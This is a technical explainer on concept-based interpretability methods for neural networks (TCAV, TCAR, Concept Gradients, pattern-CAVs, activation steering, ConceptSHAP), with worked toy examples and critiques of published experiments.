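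For the switch, we use the baseline a = b = 0. Along the path to "good" at (1, 1), the slope for a equals b, which grows from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the displacement of 1 gives +0.5. Along the path to "not bad" at (−1, −1), the slope averages −0.5 and the displacement is −1, so the result is again +0.5.

TCAV also gives 0.5 for these two inputs, but its score means that increasing a would raise the logit for half of them. The ICS value means that a receives half a unit of credit for the logit being 1 instead of 0. For "not bad", a more positive word would lower the logit, even though the negative word already there contributes to the positive result.

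| Model and input | Slope | Change for a step of 1 | ICS from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, a = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Peak, a = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Peak, a = 1.5 | −1 | −2 | 0.75 |
| Peak, a = 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Switch, "good" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Switch, "not bad" | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gate, plain horse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate, zebra | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

ICS doesn't reveal the interaction in the switch. The score for a is also +0.5 at both inputs in a model with h = (a² + b²)/2, where the two concepts never affect each other. ICS also gives stripes a score of 0 for the plain horse, because the horse has none.

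### A colour that the network ignores

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on images of red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical. They trained a small network to recognise the orientation, which it did with 100% accuracy on test images. Changing the colour of a bar moved the predicted probability by only 0.0011 on average, so colour had almost no effect on the network's predictions. The network still encoded colour, because CAVs could separate red from green perfectly at all three layers.

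With TCAV, colour was significant at two of the three layers, and its influence was positive at the first two and negative at the third. ICS for colour was close to 0 in the examples shown. For orientation, ICS was about +50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal ones.

Here TCAV can make an unused concept look important, which is the opposite of the error caused by cancellation. The slopes for colour were small, but TCAV counts only their signs. When Schrouff and colleagues retrained the CAV on resampled examples, the TCAV score of an unused concept jumped between 0 and 1. They also compared a network that uses orientation with one that ignores it. With a black image as the baseline, the two networks' ICS scores at the first layer differed by 0.36 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.41). The corresponding interval for TCAV ran from 0 to 1.

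This is good evidence against counting signs, but weaker evidence for integration. ICS differs from TCAV both in following a path and in keeping the size of the effect, so averaging the ordinary slopes might have been enough to dismiss colour.

### The baseline changes the answer

Schrouff and colleagues tried several baselines, including black, white and noisy images. None of these is neutral by default. For example, the bar network gave a white image a 100% probability of being vertical and a black image 62%. The researchers also searched for activations at which the network is most uncertain.

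The choice of baseline can have a large effect. Two versions of a standard image network (ResNet-50) were trained on images of objects pasted into scenes, one to recognise the objects and the other to recognise the scenes. At the last layer, their scores for "backpack" differed by 0.05 with the maximally uncertain baseline, 0.18 with a black image, and 0.75 with a baseline that removes a fixed amount of the concept.

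The last of these baselines is f(x) − λv, where λ sets the amount removed. The path runs along the CAV, so the integral reduces to h(f(x)) − h(f(x) − λv). RCAV uses the same kind of finite difference but adds the concept instead of removing it. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small λ makes every concept look unimportant and a large λ makes every direction look relevant. The 0.75 came from λ = 100.

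With the maximally uncertain baseline, ICS has a simple formula at the last layer of a two-class network:

ICS = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the weights of the output, and p is the predicted probability. If p is 0.9 and the angle is 60 degrees, ICS is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. At 120 degrees, where the concept counts against the class, it is also 0.1, because squaring removes the sign. So a positive ICS does not necessarily mean that adding the concept would help. The square also shrinks the score quickly when an imprecise CAV points in slightly the wrong direction.

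The scores seem to help people predict how a network will label an image. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Accuracy was 69% without explanations, 65% with concept scores for the class as a whole, and 82% when participants also saw ICS scores for each image. The study had no group that saw ordinary slopes for each image, so the benefit may come from having an explanation for each image rather than from ICS in particular.

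### Steering strength in language models

Researchers often steer language models by adding a multiple of a concept direction to the activations while the model is running, and these experiments provide more evidence about long steps. The multiple, called the steering strength, corresponds to α.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered the language model Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from "pirate" to sycophancy, with strengths from 1 to 20. Another language model graded the answers. For most traits, expression rose with steering strength, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then declined. A minority of traits, mostly to do with formatting, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased and approached zero at high strengths.

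The model may sound less like a pirate because it can no longer write sensible sentences, rather than because the concept's effect reverses, as salt's does in soup. When a response curve turns downwards, the analyst should therefore check whether the model still works properly at that point.

A curve can also turn without any breakdown. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model whose logits change linearly with α. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Let M be a token's average log-probability in texts with the concept minus its average in texts without it. After steering, the token's probability is proportional to

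p × exp(αM)

where p is its original probability. The probability rises as long as M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But steering shifts probability to tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising. Most tokens eventually fall below it and start to lose probability.

Suppose three tokens have M = 2, 1 and 0 and initial probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%. The second token's probability rises to about 32% at α = 2.25, then falls to 6% at α = 5, where the first token's probability is 94%. This happens even though every logit changes linearly with α. So whether a concept's effect is non-monotonic can depend on whether the analyst measures logits or probabilities.

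Taimeskhanov and colleagues found these rises and falls in experiments on eleven language models. Their theory predicts that the total probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, and the concept's measured presence in generated text mostly did the same. This differs from the inverted U, but the two studies used different grading and their strengths are not on a common scale. Some of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' curves departed from the S shape when punctuation displaced meaningful words.

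### When the derivative is enough

A slope predicts the effect of a step well if the slope stays nearly constant along the step. The most direct evidence on whether it does comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer along that direction or ablate the feature by setting it to zero.

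*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compares gradient predictions with the results of real interventions in four language models. In one example, a model completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak" gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed that probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results, but the researchers selected this example after the main analysis.

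Across the ablations with a nonzero effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, while a linear probe did so in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because it often predicted zero for features that were active only earlier in the text, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The gradient also predicted the size of the effects better than the probe in all four models, with an average error that was smaller by 0.11 to 0.30 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

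For steering, the predictions became less accurate as the step got longer. For small steps, the typical ratio of the real effect to the predicted one was 1.00. When Guo and colleagues scaled the step to the feature's highest observed activation, the predicted sign was still right in nearly all cases. At five times that length, the prediction was off by more than half for most features.

These results support using slopes for one input at a time. They don't rescue the TCAV score, because the switch's slopes are exactly right and still cancel. Ablation avoids that cancellation, and not because its step is longer. It moves each input towards zero, so the direction of the step depends on the input. The first-order estimate of the average effect is

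−(average activation × average slope) − covariance of activation and slope

For "good" and "not bad", a and the slope both average 0, but their covariance is 1. The estimate is therefore −1, and each phrase does lose exactly 1 when a becomes 0. The estimate fails for the peak. For its four inputs, the slopes predict changes of 0, −0.5, 1.5 and 4 when a becomes 0, but the real changes are 0, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.

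Analysts can check for this with two steps per input, one in each direction. If Δ(α) is the change in output for a step of α, then the average [Δ(α) + Δ(−α)]/2 is zero if the output follows a straight line. In the peak model with α = 1, this average is −1 at every input. In the switch model it is 0, so longer steps would add no information there.

A model's output sometimes changes linearly even over larger steps. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training. Adding between −2 and 2 units of concepts such as "agreement" and "verbosity" changed the score almost perfectly linearly. For all six concepts, the slope was about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept's direction and the output weights. This would be expected if the added vector reached the linear output nearly unchanged, so the result may not hold for steps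 at early layers.

### Steps that leave the normal range

A long step can produce an activation that no real input would. In the gate model, a striped object that isn't shaped like a horse is at (1, 0). A step of 1 moves it to (2, 0), where the logit is 1, so the model detects a zebra. The network does output that logit at (2, 0), but the result is misleading about stripes because no input has two units of them.

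One way to detect such steps is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the average, relative to how much real activations vary in that direction:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the activation after the step, and μ and C are the mean and covariance of real activations. The four inputs of the gate model all have a distance of 1.4. The point (2, 0) has a distance of 3.2. Adding stripes to the plain horse gives (1, 1), which is a real input, so the distance stays at 1.4. Nadaf's software applies this check when it swaps activations between inputs, and flags unusual activations as most suspicious when they also have a large effect. The analyst can also use the check to cut off a response curve where the distance exceeds that of nearly all real inputs. Estimating C for a layer with thousands of entries requires many inputs or some simplification.

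The far ends of the curve may depend little on the input. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a standard language model, which rescales its activations before the output, as α grows the logits approach values that depend only on the steering direction. The curves for all inputs therefore level off at the same height.

Even a finite step may not represent a change in the concept. Schrouff and colleagues moved activations across the CAV's boundary, so that the concept classifier's output changed, and searched for images that would produce the new activations. They could find images that looked identical to the originals and got the same prediction from the model.

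Guo and colleagues describe a more general limit. If a step leads in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, two networks can give the same output for every observed input and still respond to the step in opposite ways. Almost all of the length of their steering steps lay in such directions. However, each of their comparisons used at most eleven prompts, so the observed activations could vary along at most ten dimensions, in a space with hundreds or thousands. With more prompts, much of the same step might lie in directions in which activations do vary.

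## Concepts that do not lie along one direction

The methods described so far represent a concept as one direction in activation space, but a network may not store the concept that way. The clothing textures in the RCAV experiments are a likely example, because no single direction reproduced how they changed the activations of different images.

When a layer encodes a concept non-linearly, no single direction adds more of the concept at every input. This problem is separate from cancellation, which can occur when the output uses a concept non-linearly, so that more of the concept raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others. The peak, switch and gate models store concept a as one entry of the activation, so their encoding is linear and only the use is non-linear. A better description of the encoding therefore can't help with those three models, but it can help with concepts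 that linear classifiers recognise poorly.

### Regions instead of directions

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its logits are linear functions of the penultimate layer, so a successful network must arrange the activations so that a flat boundary separates any two classes. Training does not require a flat boundary between striped and unstriped animals, because the network gets no labels for stripes.

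Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penultimate layer has two entries, z₁ and z₂, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). If the tiger logit is z₁ + z₂, the zebra logit −z₁ − z₂, the lion logit z₁ − z₂ and the cow logit −z₁ + z₂, the network classifies all four correctly. But the striped animals are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. A CAV computed by subtracting the plain animals' average from the striped animals' average has length zero, because both averages are (0, 0).

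Crabbé and van der Schaar assume only that nearby activations usually agree about the concept. They define the concept density at an activation z as

ρ(z) = average of κ(z, z⁺) − average of κ(z, z⁻)

where z⁺ runs over the examples with the concept and z⁻ over those without it. The kernel κ measures similarity. A common choice is exp(−γ²‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical activations and shrinks towards 0 with distance. With γ = 1 and one example of each animal, the density is 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra, −0.48 at the lion and the cow, and 0 at the centre.

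The concept activation region could simply be the set of points with a positive density. Computing the density requires a comparison with every example, however, so Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel, which keeps only the examples that determine the boundary. The score for a class is then

TCAR = (number of class inputs inside the region) / (number of class inputs)

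In the invented case, TCAR for stripes is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared kernel and linear classifiers on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs. For each concept, such as "loop" for digits, they trained both classifiers on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested them on 100 new ones. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in later layers, and averaged 93% at the penultimate layer of the bird network. They say the gap is smaller in early layers because those layers have many more entries than there are examples, which makes it easier for a linear classifier to separate the two groups.

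An analyst with a neutral TCAV score can run a quick check by comparing the accuracy of a kernel classifier with that of the CAV's linear classifier on new examples. If the kernel classifier is much more accurate, a single CAV probably describes the concept poorly. If the two are about equally accurate, the encoding is less likely to be the problem, and it makes more sense to look at the histogram of sensitivities.

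### Overlap is not an effect

Crabbé and van der Schaar also checked the scores against human annotations. For each pair of class and concept, they calculated the proportion of the class's inputs that had the concept. They then correlated these proportions with the two scores at the penultimate layer.

| Network | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
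| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They note that TCAV associated American crows with yellow wings and missed the curve in the digit 2.

This comparison favours TCAR by design because it scores methods against the proportion of a class's inputs that contain the concept, which is what TCAR estimates. Any accurate concept classifier would therefore do well. TCAV instead estimates whether more of the concept would raise the output. If most zebra photographs contain grass, TCAR for "grass" will be close to 1 even if grass has no effect on the network's output.

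TCAR uses only the activations at one layer and the class labels, not the model's output, so replacing all the later layers would not change the score. For the switch model's class h > 0, which contains "good" and "not bad", TCAR for concept a is 0.5 because one of the two phrases has a = 1. TCAV also gives 0.5 here, but for a different reason. TCAR would be 0.5 for any concept that half the class has, whether or not the network uses it.

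A medical example in the same paper shows how easily the score can be overinterpreted. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer from the records of 171,942 men. They didn't give it the standard cancer grade (1 to 5), but a classifier could read each grade from the penultimate layer with 90–100% accuracy. TCAR associated higher grades with higher mortality, and they concluded that the network had rediscovered the grading system. The accuracy is good evidence that the network encodes the grades, though doctors compute the grade from two scores that the network did receive. The association with mortality is weaker evidence, because men with higher grades die more often in the data, and TCAR would reflect that even if the output ignored the grade. This example also used a linear kernel, so it didn't need a curved region.

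An appendix to the paper describes a way to include the output. The gradient of the density, ∇ρ, points towards more concept-like activations and can serve as a local CAV, with ∇ρ · ∇h as the sensitivity. In the invented example, this gradient points up and right for the tiger, and down and left for the zebra. The sensitivity for each animal's own logit is then about 0.07, which has the correct sign.

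The density measures how typical an activation is of the concept examples, not how much of the concept it has. It peaks near the middle of each cluster, and beyond the peak its gradient points back towards the middle. At (1.1, 1.1), slightly past the tiger, the sensitivity for the tiger logit is −0.14. Counting the signs of the sensitivities over a real cluster of tigers could therefore produce a neutral score even if stripes always raised the tiger logit.

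### The slope with respect to the concept itself

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, avoid that problem by modelling the amount of the concept. They train a concept function g, usually a second neural network, to predict the concept from the activation. Then they estimate how much the logit changes per unit of g:

CG(z) = ∇g(z) · ∇h(z) / ‖∇g(z)‖²

This formula is a version of the chain rule. If the activation were a single number, the formula would divide the slope of the logit by the slope of the concept. When the activation has many entries, many small steps raise the concept by the same amount, and the formula uses the shortest. The step ∇g/‖∇g‖² raises g by 1 if g is locally linear, and its dot product with ∇h gives the resulting change in the logit.

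Bai and colleagues first tested this on a problem with a known answer. The problem had two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65, each concept was a sine of one input, and the output was 0.3633 times the first concept plus 0.2271 times the second. The second concept's effect is therefore 0.2271 everywhere. But the slope of the output with respect to the second input falls from 0.209 at 0 to 0.040 at 1.5, because the sine flattens. The concept's slope falls from 0.920 to 0.175, so dividing the output's slope by the concept's slope gives 0.227 at both points.

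With trained networks instead of the exact formulas, Concept Gradient had a mean squared error of 0.0036, and CAVs at three layers had errors between 0.035 and 0.066. Taking square roots to get back to the units of the effects, the typical error was 0.06 for Concept Gradient and at least 0.19 for the CAVs. Part of the CAVs' error may come from a difference in units, because a sensitivity is a change per unit of activation rather than per unit of concept. The test also provides little evidence about TCAV scores, because both concepts always rise with their inputs in this range, so counting signs along the inputs would have given the right answer.

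Dividing by the concept's slope magnifies errors where that slope is small. At 1.65, the second concept's slope is 0.049, so an error of 0.01 in the output's slope changes the estimated effect by about 0.2, which is almost as large as the effect itself.

For the four animals, g = z₁z₂ is 1 for the striped ones and −1 for the others. The table gives the results for each animal's own logit.

| Animal | Activation | Concept density | TCAR | Concept Gradient |
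|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | −0.48 | 0 | −1 |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | −0.48 | 0 | −1 |

Concept Gradient correctly finds that more stripes favour "tiger" for the tiger and count against "lion" for the lion. But the four labels alone don't determine these values, because a concept function can classify every example correctly and still have the wrong slope. For example, the function z₁³z₂ fits the labels just as well, but using it lowers the tiger's value from 1 to 0.4.

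### Does it find the right concepts?

The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as bill shape. For each photograph, Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by importance and measured what share of those present were in the top 30. Concept Gradient found 98% of them on all three networks they tested, and TCAV found 61–73%. (The paper's introduction puts the gain at only 6%, which doesn't match these results.)

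This again measures agreement with labels rather than testing effects. A concept classifier that ignored the species prediction could score very well, while a perfect measure of importance would lose points for attributes that are present but not used by the network.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers built g. They usually copy the network under study and retrain it to predict the concepts, starting with the last layer and including earlier layers until accuracy stops improving. In a version that measured gradients at the input pixels, such a copy found 87% of the attributes. The same architecture with generic starting weights found 58%, although its concept predictions were 92% accurate, compared with 97% for the copy. Concept functions with a different architecture found 49–54%. An analyst should probably train several versions of g and check that they agree before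 relying on them.

Bai and colleagues came closer to measuring effects in a test on the records of 1,700 heart-attack patients, with complications as concepts and death as the output. Most of the ranking looked sensible, with another heart attack at the top (3.47) and angina at the bottom (−1.40). However, atrial fibrillation scored higher (2.29) than rupture of the heart muscle (1.62), even though rupture is usually fatal and atrial fibrillation raises the risk of death by 1.5 to 1.9 times.

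### One concept at a time or all together

The formula above treats each concept separately. Bai and colleagues also give a joint version, which collects the gradients of all the concepts in a matrix and uses its pseudo-inverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse.

The two versions can give very different effects, even with opposite signs. In the paper's example, the output is y = x₀ + x₁, and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁. Measured separately, the effects are 1 and about 1.09 (the paper prints 1.01, apparently a slip). Measured jointly, they are −9 and 10, because y = −9c₀ + 10c₁. The −9 is correct if c₁ stays fixed, because raising x₀ by 1 then requires lowering x₁ by 10, so y falls by 9.

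On the bird photographs, the joint version found only 31% of the attributes in the top 30, against 27% expected from a random ranking. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend treating concepts separately. That is reasonable for matching human labels, but the labels record only which attributes are present, not what would happen if one changed while the other 111 stayed fixed. This means the test may have scored the joint version on something that version doesn't measure. Joint estimates are also likely to be unstable when concepts are strongly correlated.

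### Cancellation remains

If g is linear, with g(z) = v · z + c and v of length 1, its gradient is v everywhere and Concept Gradient equals TCAV's sensitivity. If v has another length, the value changes but the sign doesn't.

In the peak and switch models, g equals a, so Concept Gradient gives the same slopes as before, and they still cancel. Even if a layer stored a in a curved form, the chain rule would give those same slopes as long as g recovered a perfectly.

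The benefit of Concept Gradients is in the value it gives for each input. A histogram of these values can show effects that one CAV would blur or miss. The values are also in units of the concept, so they are comparable across layers. Bai and colleagues show why units matter with a network that computes y = 0.1c₀ + c₁ but whose hidden layer stores c₀ at a hundredth of its size. At that layer, CAVs of length 1 give sensitivities of 10 for c₀ and 1 for c₁, which reverses the ranking, while Concept Gradients gives 0.1 and 1. In the bird experiment, however, different ways of scaling the gradients made almost no difference.

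Bai and colleagues list several limits. The method needs access to the network's gradients and describes only small changes, so larger changes require an intervention. Training g can take a lot of computation, and it requires more examples than a CAV because a flexible function overfits more easily. The quality of the explanation depends on how accurately g captures the concept.

### When a classifier's boundary points the wrong way

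A CAV can be misleading even when the concept lies along one direction. The usual CAV is perpendicular to a classifier's boundary. Pahde and colleagues explain that this direction can differ from the way activations change when the concept appears, because the classifier's weights also depend on distractors, which are variations in the activations unrelated to the concept.

Suppose stripes raise the first entry of an activation by 1 and don't affect the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). Lighting changes both entries, with a variance of 1 in each and a correlation of 0.8. The second entry helps estimate how much of the first is due to lighting, so a good classifier subtracts a multiple of it. If this variation is normally distributed, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from the true direction.

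If the network's logit is the negative of the second entry, adding stripes doesn't change the logit. But the sensitivity along the classifier's CAV is still 0.62 for every input, so the TCAV score is 1. More examples wouldn't correct this, because the classifier already separates striped examples from the others as well as possible.

Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-CAVs, which predict the activation from the concept label instead of the label from the activation. With t as the label, the direction is

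cov(z, t) / var(t)

When labels only distinguish "present" from "absent", the pattern-CAV is the CAV computed from a difference of averages, which points along (1, 0) in the example. In a similar test with two entries, Pahde and colleagues rotated the distractor while the model stayed insensitive to the concept. Sensitivity along the pattern-CAV remained zero, while sensitivity along the support vector machine's CAV changed with the distractor's angle.

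They also tested TCAV on synthetic birds in which one part, such as the wings, defined each species and the other parts were random. The network has to use the defining part, so they wanted scores as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance on all three networks, while CAVs from classifiers reached it only on ResNet. The ResNet result may mean very little, because if the activations came from the end of the last block, only averaging and a linear step followed, and even a random direction would have scored 0 or 1.

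A stronger test is whether removing the network's sensitivity along a CAV removes its dependence on the concept. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on skin photographs in which a timestamp appeared only with melanoma, then retrained them with a penalty on the squared sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. When every test image had a timestamp, ResNet's accuracy was 54% before retraining, 59% after retraining with a support vector machine's CAV, and 73% with a pattern-CAV. Accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 82% with the support vector machine's CAV and to 76% with the pattern-CAV. This is decent evidence for pattern-CAVs, although on hand X-rays with altered brightness, ResNet did better with the support vector machine's CAV, at 73% against 67%.

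A difference of averages also includes everything else that differs between the two sets of pictures. If the striped examples mostly show savannah and the others don't, the pattern-CAV will point partly towards savannah. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. They also recommend classifier-based CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present, because they separate the examples better. An analyst may therefore want one direction for detecting the concept and another for measuring its effect.

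### Steering directions that differ between inputs

In language models, the best steering direction may also vary from prompt to prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose an explanation that keeps each concept's own direction fixed. For a given prompt, they take the ideal steering direction to be the one from the original activation to an activation that leads to a fluent answer with the concept. This direction usually mixes several concepts, because adding a concept to an answer while keeping it fluent also changes the answer in other ways.

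In practice, people compute a steering vector by averaging over many examples, so it deviates from the ideal direction for any one prompt. According to Gao and colleagues, the deviation helps if the target concept contributes more to it than all the other concepts combined. Otherwise, the deviation delays or suppresses the target concept. The hypothesis is named for its geometry, in which the ideal direction is the axis of a cylinder and helpful and unhelpful deviations are sectors around it.

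They argue that nobody can reliably predict the helpful sectors from the ideal direction and the steering vector alone, because a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, suppose three concepts in a two-dimensional layer have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept, or a mixture of 0.6 units of the first and 0.8 of the second. The same difference may help in one case and hinder in the other.

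Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts, mainly on two language models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. When they kept more of the deviation, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the answers also broke down at lower strengths. They then checked whether prompts with similar ideal directions needed similar steering strengths. In the smaller model, the correlation between the similarity of the directions and the difference in strength was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

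That result is a reason not to choose a steering strength for one prompt by looking at similar ones. It is weaker evidence for the cylinder itself, because noisy grading of the answers could also hide a correlation. Prompts may also respond differently because the network uses the concept non-linearly, as in the switch model.

To tell these explanations apart, an analyst can measure both the concept and the output after the step. If the step adds a similar amount of the concept to two inputs but moves their outputs in opposite directions, the difference probably lies in how the network uses the concept. This requires a non-linear concept function, because a linear one always increases by the same amount for the same step.

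## Sharing credit among concepts that act together

In the gate model, the zebra logit is 1 if stripes and a horse-shaped body are both present and 0 otherwise, so neither concept produces the 1 alone. Dividing credit between them is similar to a problem in game theory, where players have to divide a payoff they earned together. The best-known solution is the Shapley value, which several researchers have applied to concepts. Related methods measure the interaction between two concepts, which is how much their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

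### Concepts as players

The analyst first assigns a value v(S) to every subset S of the concepts. This could be the logit when the concepts in S are present and all the others are at a baseline. Now suppose the concepts join one at a time, and each adds the difference between the value after it joins and the value before. The Shapley value of a concept is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of joining. For concept i among n concepts, it is

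φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S join before i.

With absent concepts set to zero, the gate's logit at (1, 1) is 1 when both stripes and body shape are present and 0 otherwise. Stripes add 0 if they join first and 1 if they join second, so their average contribution is 0.5. The same calculation gives body shape 0.5. The switch at (1, 1), the phrase "good", has the same values because a product is 0 if either factor is 0, so each of its concepts also gets 0.5.

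The phrase "not bad" also gets 0.5 for each concept, so the scores don't cancel and the average over the positive class is 0.5. But the two negative phrases get −0.5 for each concept, so the average over all four phrases is again 0. The peak has only one concept, so its Shapley value is h(a) − h(0), which is the same as the integrated score with a baseline of zero.

Equal shares of 0.5 don't reveal that the two concepts need each other. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes the general point that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other. Three very different models have the same shares:

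| Model | v(none) | v(a) | v(b) | v(both) | Share of each concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts are necessary (gate, switch) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each concept adds 0.5 independently | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either concept is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

### ConceptSHAP

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses Shapley values to divide a completeness score among concepts. This score, v(S), describes a whole dataset instead of one input. It measures how much of the network's accuracy remains when the network can use only the concepts in S.

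To compute it, they split each input into parts, such as patches of an image, and take the dot product of each part's activation with each concept direction. Dot products below a threshold become zero. They then train a small network g to turn these concept scores back into an activation, feed that activation to the remaining layers of the original network, and measure accuracy. The completeness score is

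η(S) = (accuracy from the concepts in S − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the network − chance accuracy)

If the network is 90% accurate, the concepts allow 80%, and chance is 50%, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

The importance of a concept, which Yeh and colleagues call ConceptSHAP, is its Shapley value with η as the value. It is the only score that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all concepts add up to the completeness of the whole set.
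- Symmetry: two concepts that contribute the same to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes the completeness gets 0.
- Additivity: the scores for a weighted sum of two completeness measures are the weighted sums of the scores for each.

ConceptSHAP handles the switch well. If all four phrases are equally common, the logit is equally likely to be positive or negative when only a or only b is known, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0. Together they have a completeness of 1, so each gets 0.5. Yeh and colleagues generalize this example to an output that depends on whether the number of concepts present, out of m, is odd or even. Any m − 1 of the concepts have a completeness of 0. They say TCAV might miss such concepts because it assumes a first-order relationship with the output.

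The score doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output. A per-class version measures accuracy only on inputs of one class, and the average of these scores, weighted by class size, equals the overall score. Per-class scores need careful interpretation because a concept can score higher on one class just by making the network predict that class more often, which reduces accuracy on the others.

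A bigger problem is that, as with TCAR, a concept can score highly even if the network doesn't use it. In an experiment on photographs of 50 kinds of animals, a concept whose closest patches showed grass scored highly for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The network may well rely on grass, but g could also learn to turn a high grass score into a typical squirrel activation, which would raise the completeness even if the later layers never responded to grass. The formula also measures both accuracies against the true labels, so a set of concepts can have a completeness of 1 even if the predictions made from it differ from the network's on many individual inputs.

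Most of the experiments tested how well the method finds concepts rather than how well it scores them. In one, each image contained up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Twenty people looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape those patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the completeness method, but on average only 3.9 with principal component analysis and 3.0 with ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which clusters pieces of images into concepts.

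Yeh and colleagues came closer to testing the scores in an experiment on film reviews. They found four concepts with a combined completeness of 0.97 for a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They then appended five phrases typical of one concept to every test review and recorded the network's average prediction, which had been 0.516 without the phrases.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after adding phrases | Change |
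|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harsh criticism | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2, milder negative remarks | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3, mildly positive remarks | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4, strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

All four changes have the expected sign, and Yeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts are closely related to how the network predicts. But the sizes don't follow the scores. Concept 4 has the lowest score and the second-largest effect, and the rank correlation between the scores and the sizes of the changes is exactly 0. Four concepts are too few to conclude much from that. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 outscores concept 1 because it catches weakly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. This is plausible, and it shows that a concept can be valuable for completeness without having a large effect when someone adds it. (The four scores also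 add up to 0.90 instead of the 0.97 that efficiency requires, perhaps because the empty set didn't have a value of exactly 0.)

### Scores for single images

In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) object that a class-wide score gives "steering wheel" the same importance in every picture of a car, even if no steering wheel is visible. Their method, CONE-SHAP, computes a score for each picture, then averages the scores.

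CONE-SHAP treats segments of the image as the players. It cuts the images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, and clusters similar segments into 20 concepts, as ACE does. The value of a set of segments is the drop in the class logit when they are removed from the image. An exact Shapley value for one of 80 segments would require about 10²⁴ subsets, so CONE-SHAP assumes that a segment interacts only with its neighbours, which are the segments next to it and those in the same concept. It draws five neighbours at random and considers only their subsets. The number of subsets per segment is then a small constant, so the total computation grows polynomially with the number of segments instead of exponentially. A concept's score for the class is the average of the estimated Shapley values of all its segments.

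To test the ranking, Li and colleagues removed the concepts ranked most important from images of 20 ImageNet classes, or showed the network only those concepts, and measured its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should be low when those concepts are removed and high when only they are shown.

| Ranking by | Accuracy without top concept | Accuracy without top 5 | Accuracy with only top 5 |
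|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 61.0% | 17.9% | 48.6% |
| Removing one segment at a time | 34.6% | 8.4% | 61.4% |
| Shapley values from random subsets | 34.5% | 5.9% | 63.4% |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2% | 4.7% | 67.8% |

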